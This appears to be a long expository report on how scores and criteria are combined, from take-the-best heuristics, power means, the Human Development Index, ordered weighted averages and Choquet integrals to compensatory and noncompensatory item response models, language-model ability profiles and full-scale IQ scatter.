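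Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage identified a condition under which no weighted sum can beat take-the-best. The cues must be yes-or-no, and each weight in the best weighted sum must exceed the total of all the later weights, as with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Once a cue separates two options, the remaining cues can't reverse the result even if they all point the other way, so the two rules always agree. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that 4 of the 20 data sets met this condition. In *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, Simsek (2013) examined 51 natural data sets and found that this pattern was common, as were two others that help simple rules.

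In such cases take-the-best does well because the later cues could never have changed the answer. Its success is therefore not evidence against trade-offs, or evidence that people should choose cars this way. We can check a guess about city sizes against population figures, but a car buyer who cares about both price and speed loses something they value by ignoring either one.

### Four reasons for refusing

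People may refuse a trade-off because of a moral or legal limit, a physical bottleneck, the lack of a common scale, or a wish to save effort. Better information affects each of these reasons differently.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein imagine someone in deep financial trouble who could get out of it by killing somebody. No sum of money makes up for the killing, and learning more about the money doesn't change that. Better information may show which options cross a moral limit, but it doesn't remove the limit. A moral limit usually justifies a cutoff rather than a lexicographic rule. Among the options that harm nobody, the debtor can still trade money against time. A government that put safety first lexicographically would have to pay for every tiny reduction in risk before it built any schools. Moral limits are also harder to apply to risks than to certainties, because almost any road or power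 station might kill someone.

To say that there is a physical bottleneck is to make a claim about how something works, so information can confirm or refute it. Test drives might have shown that Thierry was wrong to write off fast cars with a poor chassis, or how good the chassis had to be before extra power helped. If the bottleneck is real, better information strengthens the case for refusing the trade-off, but only while the weak part still holds back the rest. Someone may also find a way round the bottleneck, for example by fitting better brakes. Economists similarly ask whether production can get round a missing input.

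Criteria may lack a common scale because they are poorly measured or because people disagree about values. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that combining reasons requires a common currency, which may be difficult or impossible to find. Thierry's brake scores were averages of magazine ratings, and he could hardly have said what a rise from 2.33 to 2.66 was worth to him. Stopping distances in metres would have made the question easier. Roy and Słowiński (2013), in *Questions guiding the choice of a multicriteria decision aiding method*, describe a harder case. Four parties had to decide where two Swiss cantons should burn their waste, and compared 17 plans on 20 criteria, ranging from ecology to law and psychology. Roy and Słowiński call such varied criteria strongly non-compensatory. But variety is not enough to rule out trade-offs, since people weigh salary against location whenever they choose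 between jobs. The four parties' disagreement about how much each criterion mattered is a better reason for caution, because further measurements would not have settled it.

Saving effort is a much weaker reason to refuse trade-offs when information is easy to get and process. Elimination by aspects suits someone with two hundred flats to look through in one evening, or an employer with a pile of applications, but it is harder to justify when all the details are in a spreadsheet. A related argument for simple rules can still apply then. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives a procedure like take-the-best as the optimal one for someone who is unsure how reliable the cues are. Collecting more past cases removes that uncertainty, because they show how much weight each cue deserves, but collecting more cues does not.

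## What lies between averaging and taking the worst score?

An examiner may want a weak score to count for more than it does in a plain average, without letting it determine the result on its own. Three families of formulas allow this. Each includes the lowest score, the plain average and the highest score as special cases, with many settings in between. The families differ in their assumptions about the scales and in how many numbers the examiner has to supply.

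### Power means

A power mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and then reverses the power:

Mₚ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and with p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Economists use the same formula to describe how inputs combine in production, and researchers have applied it to AI systems' scores on tests of general ability. The table shows the results for the three candidates from the opening example.

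| p | Name | Even (65, 65, 65, 65) | Uneven (95, 95, 90, 20) | Specialist (50, 50, 50, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards ∞ | Highest score | 65 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 65 | 81.5 | 66.1 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 65 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 65 | 63.5 | 59.5 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 65 | 48.7 | 57.1 |
| towards −∞ | Lowest score | 65 | 20 | 50 |

Even comes first when p is below about 0.11, and Uneven comes first when p is between about 0.11 and 17. Above that, Specialist comes first because of its single perfect score.

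The trade-off rate explains these results. Under a power mean, one more point on a test with score a makes up for losing roughly (b/a)^(1−p) points on a test with score b. Uneven scores 20 on Test 4 and 95 on Test 1, so one point on Test 4 is worth one point on Test 1 under the arithmetic mean, 4.75 points under the geometric mean and about 23 under the harmonic mean. A power mean with p below 1 is therefore still compensatory while all the scores are above zero, but the lower a score falls, the more points on other tests it takes to make up for each further point lost. Such a mean also ranks options exactly as an additive value model with curved value functions does. The square-root values that helped the balanced product earlier correspond to p = 1/2.

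A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, because it multiplies the scores together. If Uneven scored 0 on Test 4, the arithmetic mean would still be 70 and the power mean with p = 1/2 would be 52.5, but the geometric mean would be 0. One mark on Test 4 would raise it to 30. Every power mean with a negative p also falls to 0 if any score is 0. This is reasonable if a zero means that something indispensable is entirely missing, but much less so if the test was too hard to register a modest amount of skill, since the total then depends mostly on whether a candidate picked up a stray mark.

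The geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero point. Suppose the examiners give everyone ten extra points on every test. Each arithmetic mean rises by ten and the order stays the same. But the geometric means become 75 for Even, 75.8 for Uneven and 69.8 for Specialist, so Uneven overtakes Even. Changing the unit of one test doesn't change the ranking by geometric mean. Marking Test 4 out of 1,000 changed the ranking by plain average, but it multiplies all three geometric means by the same factor.

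### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has used two rules to combine a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per person into its Human Development Index (HDI). It first converts each of the three into an index that normally lies between 0 and 1. The HDI was the arithmetic mean of these indices before 2010 and has been their geometric mean since (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*).

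The Human Development Index switched from the arithmetic mean of its three dimensions to the geometric mean to make them less substitutable, according to Urzúa and Vilbert (2024) in *An Oddity in the Human Development Index*. Under the old formula, a country with indices of 0.6 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0.2 for income scored 0.40, the same as a country with 0.4 on all three. Under the new formula, the first country scores 0.36 and the second still scores 0.40.

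In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, a critic applied the old and new formulas to the same data to isolate the effect of the switch. It considerably lowered the scores of countries with a low HDI, a disproportionate number of which were in sub-Saharan Africa. This is expected because the geometric mean responds to ratios. A country with indices of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 has the same absolute gaps as the lopsided country above, but its score falls by only 0.02, compared with 0.04 for the poorer country. In NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, a defender of the index denied that its design was biased against the continent. Lower scores alone don't prove bias, since a country's score can fall without its rank changing.

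A more serious objection comes from Ravallion (2012), who argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise it. Suppose, for example, that the lopsided country's life expectancy index falls from 0.60 to 0.57. Under the old formula, its income index would have to rise by 0.03 to keep the HDI constant. Under the new one, a rise of about 0.01 is enough, because income is the country's weakest dimension and gains there now count for more. The reform was meant to stop strengths from compensating for weaknesses, but in countries that were poor enough, it let a smaller rise in income make up for the same loss of life expectancy.

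Ravallion also found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the index had seemed to put a low value on longevity in poor countries even before the reform, and the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed the rates at which it traded life expectancy for income.

Anand calls Ravallion's criticism compelling. Zambrano replied in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (2017) by comparing the HDI with the alternative indices that Ravallion proposed, which the economist Satya Chakravarty had developed. Zambrano agreed that the alternatives had more sensible trade-offs, but found that the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. He traced both faults to particular assumptions behind the formulas and showed how to build an index without them. His paradox shows the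 risk of choosing an average by the ranking it produces, since a plausible ranking can rest on trade-offs that are hard to defend.

### Weighting the ranks

In *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, Yager (1988) proposed attaching weights to ranks instead of named dimensions. To compute an ordered weighted average (OWA), the examiner sorts a candidate's scores from best to worst, multiplies the best by w₁, the second best by w₂ and so on, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1.

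With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the worst score counts four times as much as the best. Uneven gets 9.5 + 19 + 27 + 8 = 63.5, Specialist gets 55 and Even still gets 65. A zero on one test no longer makes the total zero. If Uneven scored nothing on Test 4, its total would drop by only eight points, to 55.5.

Yager measured how close a set of weights comes to taking the best score with a number called orness:

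orness = ((n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + wₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

Orness is 1 for taking the best score, where one good result is enough ("or"), 0 for taking the worst, where every result must be good ("and"), and one half for the plain average. The weights above give an orness of (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 1/3.

Orness is a convenient summary of the weights, but it doesn't determine the ranking. Weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, which select the third-best score, also have an orness of one third. They give Even 65, Uneven 90 and Specialist 50, so Uneven now ranks first by a wide margin, which it didn't under the earlier weights. The new weights ignore the worst score, which the earlier ones weighted most heavily.

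People often find it easier to say "most of the tests should go well" than to supply four weights. Yager's method turns such a phrase into weights. The examiner chooses a function Q(r) that says how fully the phrase is satisfied when a proportion r of the tests go well, with Q(0) = 0 and Q(1) = 1. The weight on the ith best score is then Q(i/n) − Q((i − 1)/n), the amount that the ith good result adds to Q.

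One common choice for "most" is Q(r) = r², which rises slowly at first. For four tests it gives weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and totals of 65 for Even, 60.6 for Uneven and 53.1 for Specialist. Another examiner might take "most" to mean "more than half", so that Q jumps from 0 to 1 just above r = 1/2. With four tests, that puts all the weight on the third-best score. A candidate's total then reaches a given level exactly when at least three of the four scores do, and Uneven comes first with 90. Both readings of "most" are natural, but they produce different winners.

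An OWA avoids the geometric mean's trouble with the zero point, since adding ten points to every test score adds ten to every total. But unlike a geometric mean, it has the drawback that the total can change when some scores are combined first. Suppose the examiners use Q(r) = r² and first combine Tests 3 and 4 into a section mark. For two tests the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so Uneven's 90 and 20 become 37.5. Replacing each of those scores with 37.5 lowers the total from 60.6 to 51.9.

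Marichal's *Aggregation Functions for Multicriteria Decision Aid* presents a theorem about rules under which a higher score never lowers the combined score. Among these rules, only the lowest score, the highest score and the plain average have both of two properties: the result rescales with the scores when their zero point and unit change, and it stays the same when examiners replace each score in part of the list with the rule's result for that part. Anyone who wants a rule between the average and the lowest score therefore has to choose which property to give up.

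### Giving weights to groups

An OWA treats all the tests as interchangeable, which is wrong if two of them overlap or if one is indispensable. The Choquet integral allows for both by giving a weight to every group of tests. A function μ, called a capacity, assigns these weights. The empty group gets 0, the full group gets 1, and adding a test to a group never lowers the group's weight.

Grabisch's *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making* introduces the idea with an example of three students marked out of 20. The school cares more about science than literature, so it starts with weights of 3 each for mathematics and physics and 2 for literature.

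| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted average | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.62 | 14.9 |

The weighted average puts A first. Suppose the school prefers C, who has no weak subject, and thinks the two sciences partly measure the same thing. Grabisch's capacity gives 0.45 to mathematics alone, 0.45 to physics alone and 0.3 to literature alone, which keeps the ratio of the original weights. Mathematics and physics together get only 0.5, much less than the sum of their separate values. Either science together with literature gets 0.9, more than the sum of their separate values.

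The calculation starts at the lowest mark and works up. All three of A's marks are at least 10, which contributes 10 × 1 = 10. Mathematics and physics are both at least 16, and the extra 6 points add 6 × 0.5 = 3. Only mathematics reaches 18, which adds 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. The total is 13.9. All three of C's marks are at least 14, and physics and literature are both one point higher, which adds 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, for a total of 14.9.

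If the weight of every group is the sum of its members' weights, this procedure gives the weighted average. If the weight depends only on how many dimensions a group contains, it gives an OWA. A capacity can also create a veto by giving every group without literature a weight of zero, so that the total can never exceed the literature mark. Grabisch reports that Mitsubishi Electric used the method in 1991 to design small loudspeakers, with one setting that favoured original designs despite possible weak points and another that favoured balanced designs for the average customer.

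Weights on groups are harder to interpret than ordinary weights, so analysts summarise them with two indices. One, the Shapley value, comes from game theory and measures the overall importance of a dimension. To calculate it for literature, analysts add the subjects to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the group's weight rises when literature joins. The weight rises by 0.3 when literature comes first, 0.45 when it comes second and 0.5 when it comes last, which averages 0.417. The same calculation gives 0.292 for each science, so literature is the most important subject by this measure, even though it has the smallest weight on its own.

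The interaction index measures overlap between two dimensions. A negative index means redundancy, so that doing well on one is nearly enough, and a positive index means synergy. Without literature, mathematics and physics together have a weight of 0.5, which is 0.4 less than the sum of their separate weights. Once literature is in the group, each science alone adds 0.6 but the two together add only 0.7, which is 0.5 less than the sum. The index for mathematics and physics is the average of these two differences, −0.45. Literature has an index of +0.1 with each science.

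### Is the extra machinery needed?

Marichal argues that an ordinary weighted average can't do what the school wants. Compared with A, student C is four points worse in mathematics, one point worse in physics and five points better in literature. When the two sciences have equal weights, C can rank above A only if literature has a larger weight than either science, which contradicts the school's priorities.

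But the Shapley values show that Grabisch's capacity also makes literature the most important subject. Using those values as ordinary weights gives A 14.1, B 13.9 and C 14.7, the same order. A weighted harmonic mean with the original 3, 3, 2 weights also produces this order, with scores of 14.4, 12.1 and 14.6. The school could have got its preferred ranking from a much simpler rule. Grabisch also argues that the sciences overlap because students who are good at one are usually good at the other. But, as with the cost and comfort of cars, a correlation doesn't determine how to value the two together.

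*Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2004) makes a better case for the Choquet integral, using the example of a university director who chooses students for a management course by their scores in mathematics, statistics and languages. Among students with 16 in mathematics, the director prefers 11 in statistics and 9 in languages to 13 and 7, because a strong mathematician probably needs languages more than extra statistics. Among students with only 6 in mathematics, the director prefers 13 and 7, because statistics can make up for some of the missing scientific skill.

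This reversal violates preferential independence, so a Choquet integral can reproduce it but no additive value model or weighted power mean can. Grabisch's capacity works if statistics replaces physics and the joint weight of statistics and languages is lowered from 0.9 to 0.8. Of the students strong in mathematics, the one better at languages then gets 12.25 and the one better at statistics gets 11.35. Of those weak in mathematics, the one better at languages gets 9.3 and the one better at statistics gets 9.5. The effective weights change with the order of a student's marks. When mathematics is the best mark and languages the worst, an extra point in languages adds 0.5 to the total, while one in statistics adds only 0.05. When statistics is the best mark and mathematics the worst, an extra point in languages adds 0.35 and one in statistics adds 0.45.

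As long as the order of the marks stays the same, however, a Choquet integral is a weighted average with fixed weights. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, use this to construct a case that the integral can't represent. On a scale from −10 to 10, some students have 4 in mathematics and others −1, but all have their best mark in statistics and their worst in languages. The director's preferences reverse as before, but the order of the marks is the same for everyone, so no capacity fits. Researchers have responded with more flexible versions. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes a capacity that changes with the level of the marks, so that mathematics and physics can be redundant below 25 out of 30 and reinforce each other above it.

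### The cost of flexibility

A capacity on n dimensions has 2ⁿ − 2 free values, because every group of dimensions needs its own weight except the empty group and the full one. Three dimensions need 6 values, four need 14, and ten need 1,022, which is more than any examiner can supply with confidence.

The usual remedy is to allow interactions only between pairs, which Grabisch and Labreuche consider probably the best compromise in practice. Ten dimensions then require 55 numbers, and the formula is easy to read. The total is a weighted average of the scores, with the Shapley values as weights, minus half of each pair's interaction index times the gap between its two scores. Suppose two equally important tests have scores of 90 and 30. With no interaction, the total is 60. An index of +0.4 lowers it by 12 to 48, and an index of −0.4 raises it by 12 to 72. At +1 the total is the lower score,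 and at −1 it is the higher one. Another remedy is to combine similar dimensions first. In a 1988 study of printed colour images, Tanaka and Sugeno reduced fifteen criteria to three groups before assigning weights.

Even a small model can be hard to pin down from examples. Grabisch and Roubens, in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, invented five trainee drivers of military vehicles, named after Arthurian knights, with scores for marksmanship, speed of spotting targets, driving and communication. The instructor ranks Lancelot first for scoring 0.75 on everything, and Arthur last because he communicates badly, although he is perfect at both spotting and hitting targets. No weighted average reproduces the full ranking while also respecting the instructor's view of which criteria matter most. (Without that restriction, weights of 0, 0.25, 0.37 and 0.38 would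 do it, but they ignore marksmanship altogether.)

Grabisch and Roubens then fitted capacities to overall scores for the five trainees. In one version the fit was exact, and marksmanship and speed had an interaction index of +0.09, which indicates slight synergy. When the instructor raised Yvain's overall score from 0.70 to 0.85, the fit was still exact but the index fell to −0.01. Raising Erec's from 0.5 to 0.6 as well lowered it to −0.15, which indicates redundancy, although nobody had changed their mind about how the two skills were related.

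A ranking contains even less information than overall scores. Marichal ranks Grabisch's three students in the same order using a different capacity, under which the interaction between mathematics and physics is −0.2 instead of −0.45. In *On the robustness of the sign of nonadditivity index*, Kaldjob Kaldjob, Mayag and Bouyssou show that, for a finite set of options, even the sign of a related index can depend on which of several equally good numerical models the analyst picks. An analyst who wants to claim that two abilities overlap should therefore check whether the sign is the same in every model that fits the judgments.

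## Can test data show whether one ability makes up for another?

The schools and instructors in Grabisch's examples could decide how far one skill should offset another, but how abilities combine when people solve problems is an empirical question. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which pupils can solve only if they can handle both fractions and equations. Other problems can be solved in more than one way. A pupil can find the lowest point of the curve y = x² − 6x + 11 by calculus or by completing the square, so knowing either method makes up for not knowing the other. Researchers see only which questions each person got right, and have to infer from that how the abilities combined.

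### One curve or several

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind tests such as the TOEFL, models the probability that a person answers a question correctly. In a common version, this probability is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and the slope a sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. Researchers estimate θ, a and b together from a table of right and wrong answers, usually on a scale where ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

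With two abilities, the formula can take either of two forms:

Compensatory: P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Noncompensatory: P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

The compensatory form puts a weighted sum of the abilities into a single curve, with d as the question's overall difficulty. The noncompensatory form, which Sympson proposed in 1978 and Whitely in 1980, gives each ability its own curve and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so the weaker ability limits the chance of success. This form needs more parameters, because each question has a separate difficulty for every ability. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), a study of a physics test, describes the compensatory form as the most common.

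Suppose both slopes are 1, all the difficulties are 0, and someone has abilities of 3 and −3. The compensatory form gives a success rate of σ(0) = 0.50, while the noncompensatory form gives 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. If the stronger ability rises from 3 to 5, the compensatory rate increases to 0.88, but the noncompensatory rate increases only to 0.047.

Part of the initial gap arises because the noncompensatory question is harder for everyone. A person with two average abilities has a 0.50 chance of answering correctly under the compensatory form and a 0.25 chance under the noncompensatory form. Lowering both difficulties in the noncompensatory form to about −0.88 raises the average person's chance to 0.50, but the uneven person's chance is still only 0.11.

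Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, wrote both forms as one formula. If f₁ and f₂ stand for a₁(θ₁ − b₁) and a₂(θ₂ − b₂), then

P = e^(f₁ + f₂) / (1 + e^(f₁ + f₂) + μ(e^f₁ + e^f₂))

Setting μ = 0 gives the compensatory form, μ = 1 gives the noncompensatory form, and values in between give partial compensation. The μ term matters most for people whose abilities are uneven. In the first example, setting μ = 1 adds about 20 to a denominator of 2, which cuts the success rate by more than nine tenths. For someone with abilities of 3 and 3, it lowers the rate only from 0.998 to 0.907.

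### Skills that a person either has or lacks

Cognitive diagnosis models replace continuous abilities with a list of skills that each person either has or lacks. A table called the Q-matrix lists the skills relevant to each question. In the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), a person needs all the listed skills to meet the question's requirement. In the DINO model, which has an "or" gate, any one of them is enough. These are the conjunctive and disjunctive rules from the start of the report, but they allow for slips and guesses. The slip parameter s is the chance that someone who meets the requirement gets the question wrong, and the guess parameter g is the chance that someone who doesn't meet it gets the question right.

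Researchers have often tested these models on a set of fraction problems that Kikumi Tatsuoka published in 1990. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) describes the data as 536 middle school students' answers to 20 subtraction problems. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) treats 5/3 − 3/4 as requiring only finding a common denominator, and 3⅜ − 2⅚ as also requiring writing whole numbers as fractions and subtracting whole numbers. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.2 for the harder problem, a student with two of the three skills has a 20 percent chance of answering correctly under DINA, the same as a student with none. Under DINO, that student has a 90 percent chance, the same as a student with all three.

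DINA is clearly more plausible for this problem. DINO suits cases with several possible causes. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* notes that insomnia, for example, can come from either anxiety or depression. Test theorists call DINO compensatory, although decision researchers usually call the disjunctive rule noncompensatory.

The fraction problems also show that a test may not reveal whether a student has each skill it requires. An older analysis lists eight skills, and *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) points out that only two of them are ever tested alone, while the other six appear only in combination. Suppose every problem that needs a common denominator also needs the student to subtract numerators. Under DINA, a student who can't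 subtract numerators is equally likely to fail these problems whether or not they can find a common denominator, so their answers don't show whether they have that skill. A test meant to show how skills combine therefore also needs questions that isolate each skill.

Even with better questions, the answer depends on how researchers define the skills. *Equivalency of the DINA Model and a Constrained General Diagnostic Model* (von Davier, 2011) showed that redefining the skills turns DINA into an equivalent compensatory model. For example, the three fraction skills could be replaced with a single one, "can do all three". The harder problem then depends on only one skill, so there is no other skill that could make up for it. The two descriptions predict the same test answers, so no data can distinguish between them.

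Continuous abilities raise the same issue. An analyst can describe a student by algebra and geometry, or by overall mathematics and the difference between algebra and geometry. *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) argues for the compensatory form on the grounds that it follows from requiring a model to be monotone in every such coordinate system. But anyone who thinks algebra and geometry are distinct skills has no reason to accept this requirement. Data can test whether one ability makes up for another only after the analyst has specified the abilities.

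### Why the two forms often fit equally well

Spray and colleagues simulated a 20-question test under the compensatory form, then chose parameters for the noncompensatory form that matched it as closely as possible. They calculated how many people's total scores a researcher would need from each form to tell the forms apart, with a 1 percent risk of a false alarm and a 95 percent chance of detecting a real difference. They also imagined an ideal observer who knows both formulas and sees two people's abilities and their answers to one question, with one answer from each form. The observer has to say which form produced which answer, and would be right half the time by guessing.

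| Correlation between abilities | People at least 2 standard deviations apart on the two abilities | Total scores needed from each form | Ideal observer's success on the most revealing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 1,678 | 55.5% |
| 0.25 | 10.2% | 3,242 | 54.5% |
| 0.50 | 4.6% | 7,466 | 53.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 15,311 | 51.9% |

The second column, which follows from the normal distribution, explains most of the pattern. The two forms differ mainly for people who are strong on one ability and weak on the other. When the abilities correlate at 0.75, only about one person in 200 is that uneven.

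Total scores discard information about which questions each person got right, so the sample sizes make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Spray and colleagues also estimated μ from 2,000 simulated people's answers to individual questions. On average, their estimates were at most about 0.11 too high when the true value was 0, and 0.20 to 0.29 too low when it was 1. That was close enough to tell the two forms apart, but they still thought doing so would be difficult without prior knowledge of the questions or the abilities.

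A good fit for the compensatory model is weak evidence that one ability makes up for another. DeMars (2016), in *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models*, simulated data in which abilities made up for each other only partly. The best-fitting model was generally either the true one or the fully compensatory one, which was wrong for these data.

Using the wrong form can distort estimates of people's abilities even when it fits well on average. Tamano and colleagues worked out what happens when a researcher fits the compensatory form but the noncompensatory one is true. People who are much stronger in one ability than the other fail questions that the fitted model predicts they will pass, so it underestimates their abilities, especially the stronger one. The errors are largest for these people, who are rare and whose answers could have revealed that the form was wrong. Estimates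 for people near the average on both abilities are slightly too high.

Studies of real exams have given mixed results. *An Optimal Choice of Cognitive Diagnostic Model for Second Language Listening Comprehension* examined seven questions that each needed more than one skill, and selected compensatory models for four and the noncompensatory DINA model for three. Its statistical test only checks whether a simple model fits significantly worse than a general one, so passing it is weak evidence for the simple model. *Research on the Cognitive Diagnosis of Chinese Listening Comprehension Ability* found that DINA fitted worse than the compensatory DINO model, and tentatively inferred that listening skills compensate for one another.

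That inference looks doubtful. DINA and DINO both fitted much worse than the reduced reparameterized unified model, in which each missing skill lowers the chance of success by its own factor. The Chinese study lists this model as compensatory, but *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) classes it as conjunctive. It is more likely that DINA and DINO fitted poorly because they are too rigid, since neither distinguishes a student who lacks one of three skills from a student who lacks two.

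### Models fitted to language models' answers

Language models ought to be good subjects for this research because their abilities tend to be uneven, and the two forms disagree about uneven profiles. This advantage shrinks to the extent that their benchmark totals rise and fall together. But most researchers who have fitted ability models to language models' answers decided in advance how the abilities combine. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) weights a model's abilities separately for each question, which is the compensatory form. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts DINA because multi-step mathematics problems commonly need several skills at once. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) explains both DINA and DINO but assumes DINA in its own study. All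 three choices may be reasonable, but DINA assumes that skills can't make up for each other, so a profile estimated under it is no evidence that an AI system's skills can't.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests an assumption about how many abilities the safety benchmark HarmBench measures, not about how those abilities combine.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms directly in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave 1,040 planning problems to 11 open-weight language models, which answered immediately, after step-by-step reasoning, or with files for keeping notes. The researchers treated each combination of model and method as a separate test-taker, about 30 in all. They fitted formulas with one to four abilities and checked how well each formula predicted answers left out of the fitting.

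| Formula | Prediction error (lower is better) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 0.353 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, noncompensatory | 0.325 | 86.1% |

Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers what an action requires and changes, while structural enumeration covers what is reachable at all. Larger models were better at the first but barely better at the second. The researchers conclude that weakness in either ability can limit performance in a way that strength in the other can't fully offset.

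The comparison can't support that conclusion because its compensatory formula, σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), used the same weights on every problem. Every answer then depends on the two abilities only through their total, θ₁ + θ₂. This makes the formula equivalent to the one-ability formula, so it could hardly have done much better than that formula did. A fair comparison would use a compensatory formula that lets some problems depend more on θ₁ and others more on θ₂. Without one, the results favour two abilities over one but don't show how the two combine.

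Even the case for two abilities is somewhat uncertain. Huang and colleagues also report a Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that favours the noncompensatory formula, but the published figures imply that it was calculated with a sample size of nine. The BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily in larger samples, and with 30 test-takers it would favour a single ability. The predictions of left-out answers are better evidence, and they favour two abilities.

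An experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence about compensation. On problems that required working out which facts can ever become true, the model Qwen3.5-27B was right 56.9 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 70 percent when the researchers supplied a complete list of reachable facts, but fell to 35.4 percent when it had to write a program to enumerate them, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or enumerated the facts incorrectly. So its programming did not make up for its weakness at enumeration. Similarly, a system that reads diagrams badly might fail to write a program that reads them for it.

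The supplied information made little difference on the other two kinds of structural problem. Accuracy went from 53.8 to 52.3 percent on one and from 6.9 to 10 percent on the other, so enumeration can't be the only bottleneck. Across all eight kinds of problem, the model's program enumerated correctly 325 times out of 1,040, and the model then gave the right answer every time. A model that writes better programs might therefore make up for weak enumeration. The largest models in the study had only 27 billion parameters, so larger ones may be able to do this.

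## Does an uneven profile make an overall IQ score meaningless?

Psychologists who give intelligence tests usually don't specify how abilities combine within a single question. They add up the scores from several short tests and report the total as an IQ. Many learned in training to disregard the total when a person's scores differ too much, and researchers have since checked that advice using data from several thousand people.

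### How a full-scale IQ is built

The Wechsler scales are among the most widely used intelligence tests, and the WISC-V is the current edition for children. Its full-scale IQ is a composite score, a single number computed from several subtest scores. *Investigating the Structure of the French WISC–V (WISC–VFR) for Five Age Groups* lists the seven subtests that count towards it, from five domains. The examiner converts the child's result on each subtest to a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, then adds the seven numbers and converts the sum to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The table shows two imaginary children.

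| Subtest | Domain | Ida | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Verbal comprehension | 10 | 14 |
| Vocabulary | Verbal comprehension | 10 | 14 |
| Matrix Reasoning | Fluid reasoning (solving new problems) | 10 | 12 |
| Figure Weights | Fluid reasoning | 10 | 12 |
| Block Design | Visual spatial | 10 | 10 |
| Digit Span | Working memory | 10 | 4 |
| Coding | Processing speed | 10 | 4 |
| Sum | | 70 | 70 |

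Both children's subtest scores add up to 70, which is the average sum, so both have a full-scale IQ of about 100. One more point on Vocabulary makes up for one fewer point on Coding, however low the Coding score already is. Verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning each count twice as much as each of the other domains, because they contribute two subtests each.

By giving three more subtests, the examiner can also compute an index score for each domain, on the same scale as the IQ. Scatter is the spread of one person's scores across the subtests or indexes, which is zero for Ida and large for Tom.

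### The rule against using the total

On many common tests, psychologists call scatter significant when a person's highest and lowest indexes differ by at least 23 points, or about 1.5 standard deviations (Slaughter, 2023, *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*). Someone who scored 105 for verbal comprehension and 82 for perceptual reasoning would just meet this threshold. In such cases, test manuals and handbooks advise psychologists to interpret the indexes instead of the full-scale IQ. McGill (2016) tested this advice, which he named the "variability hypothesis", in *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score*.

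The advice owes much to Alan Kaufman, whose 1979 guide to an earlier Wechsler test shifted attention from the total to the pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Kaufman and Dawn Flanagan later warned that unusually large scatter can affect how a full-scale IQ should be read. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* explains that the total is meant to estimate general ability, which psychologists infer from what the subtests have in common, so it represents that ability less well when they have less in common.

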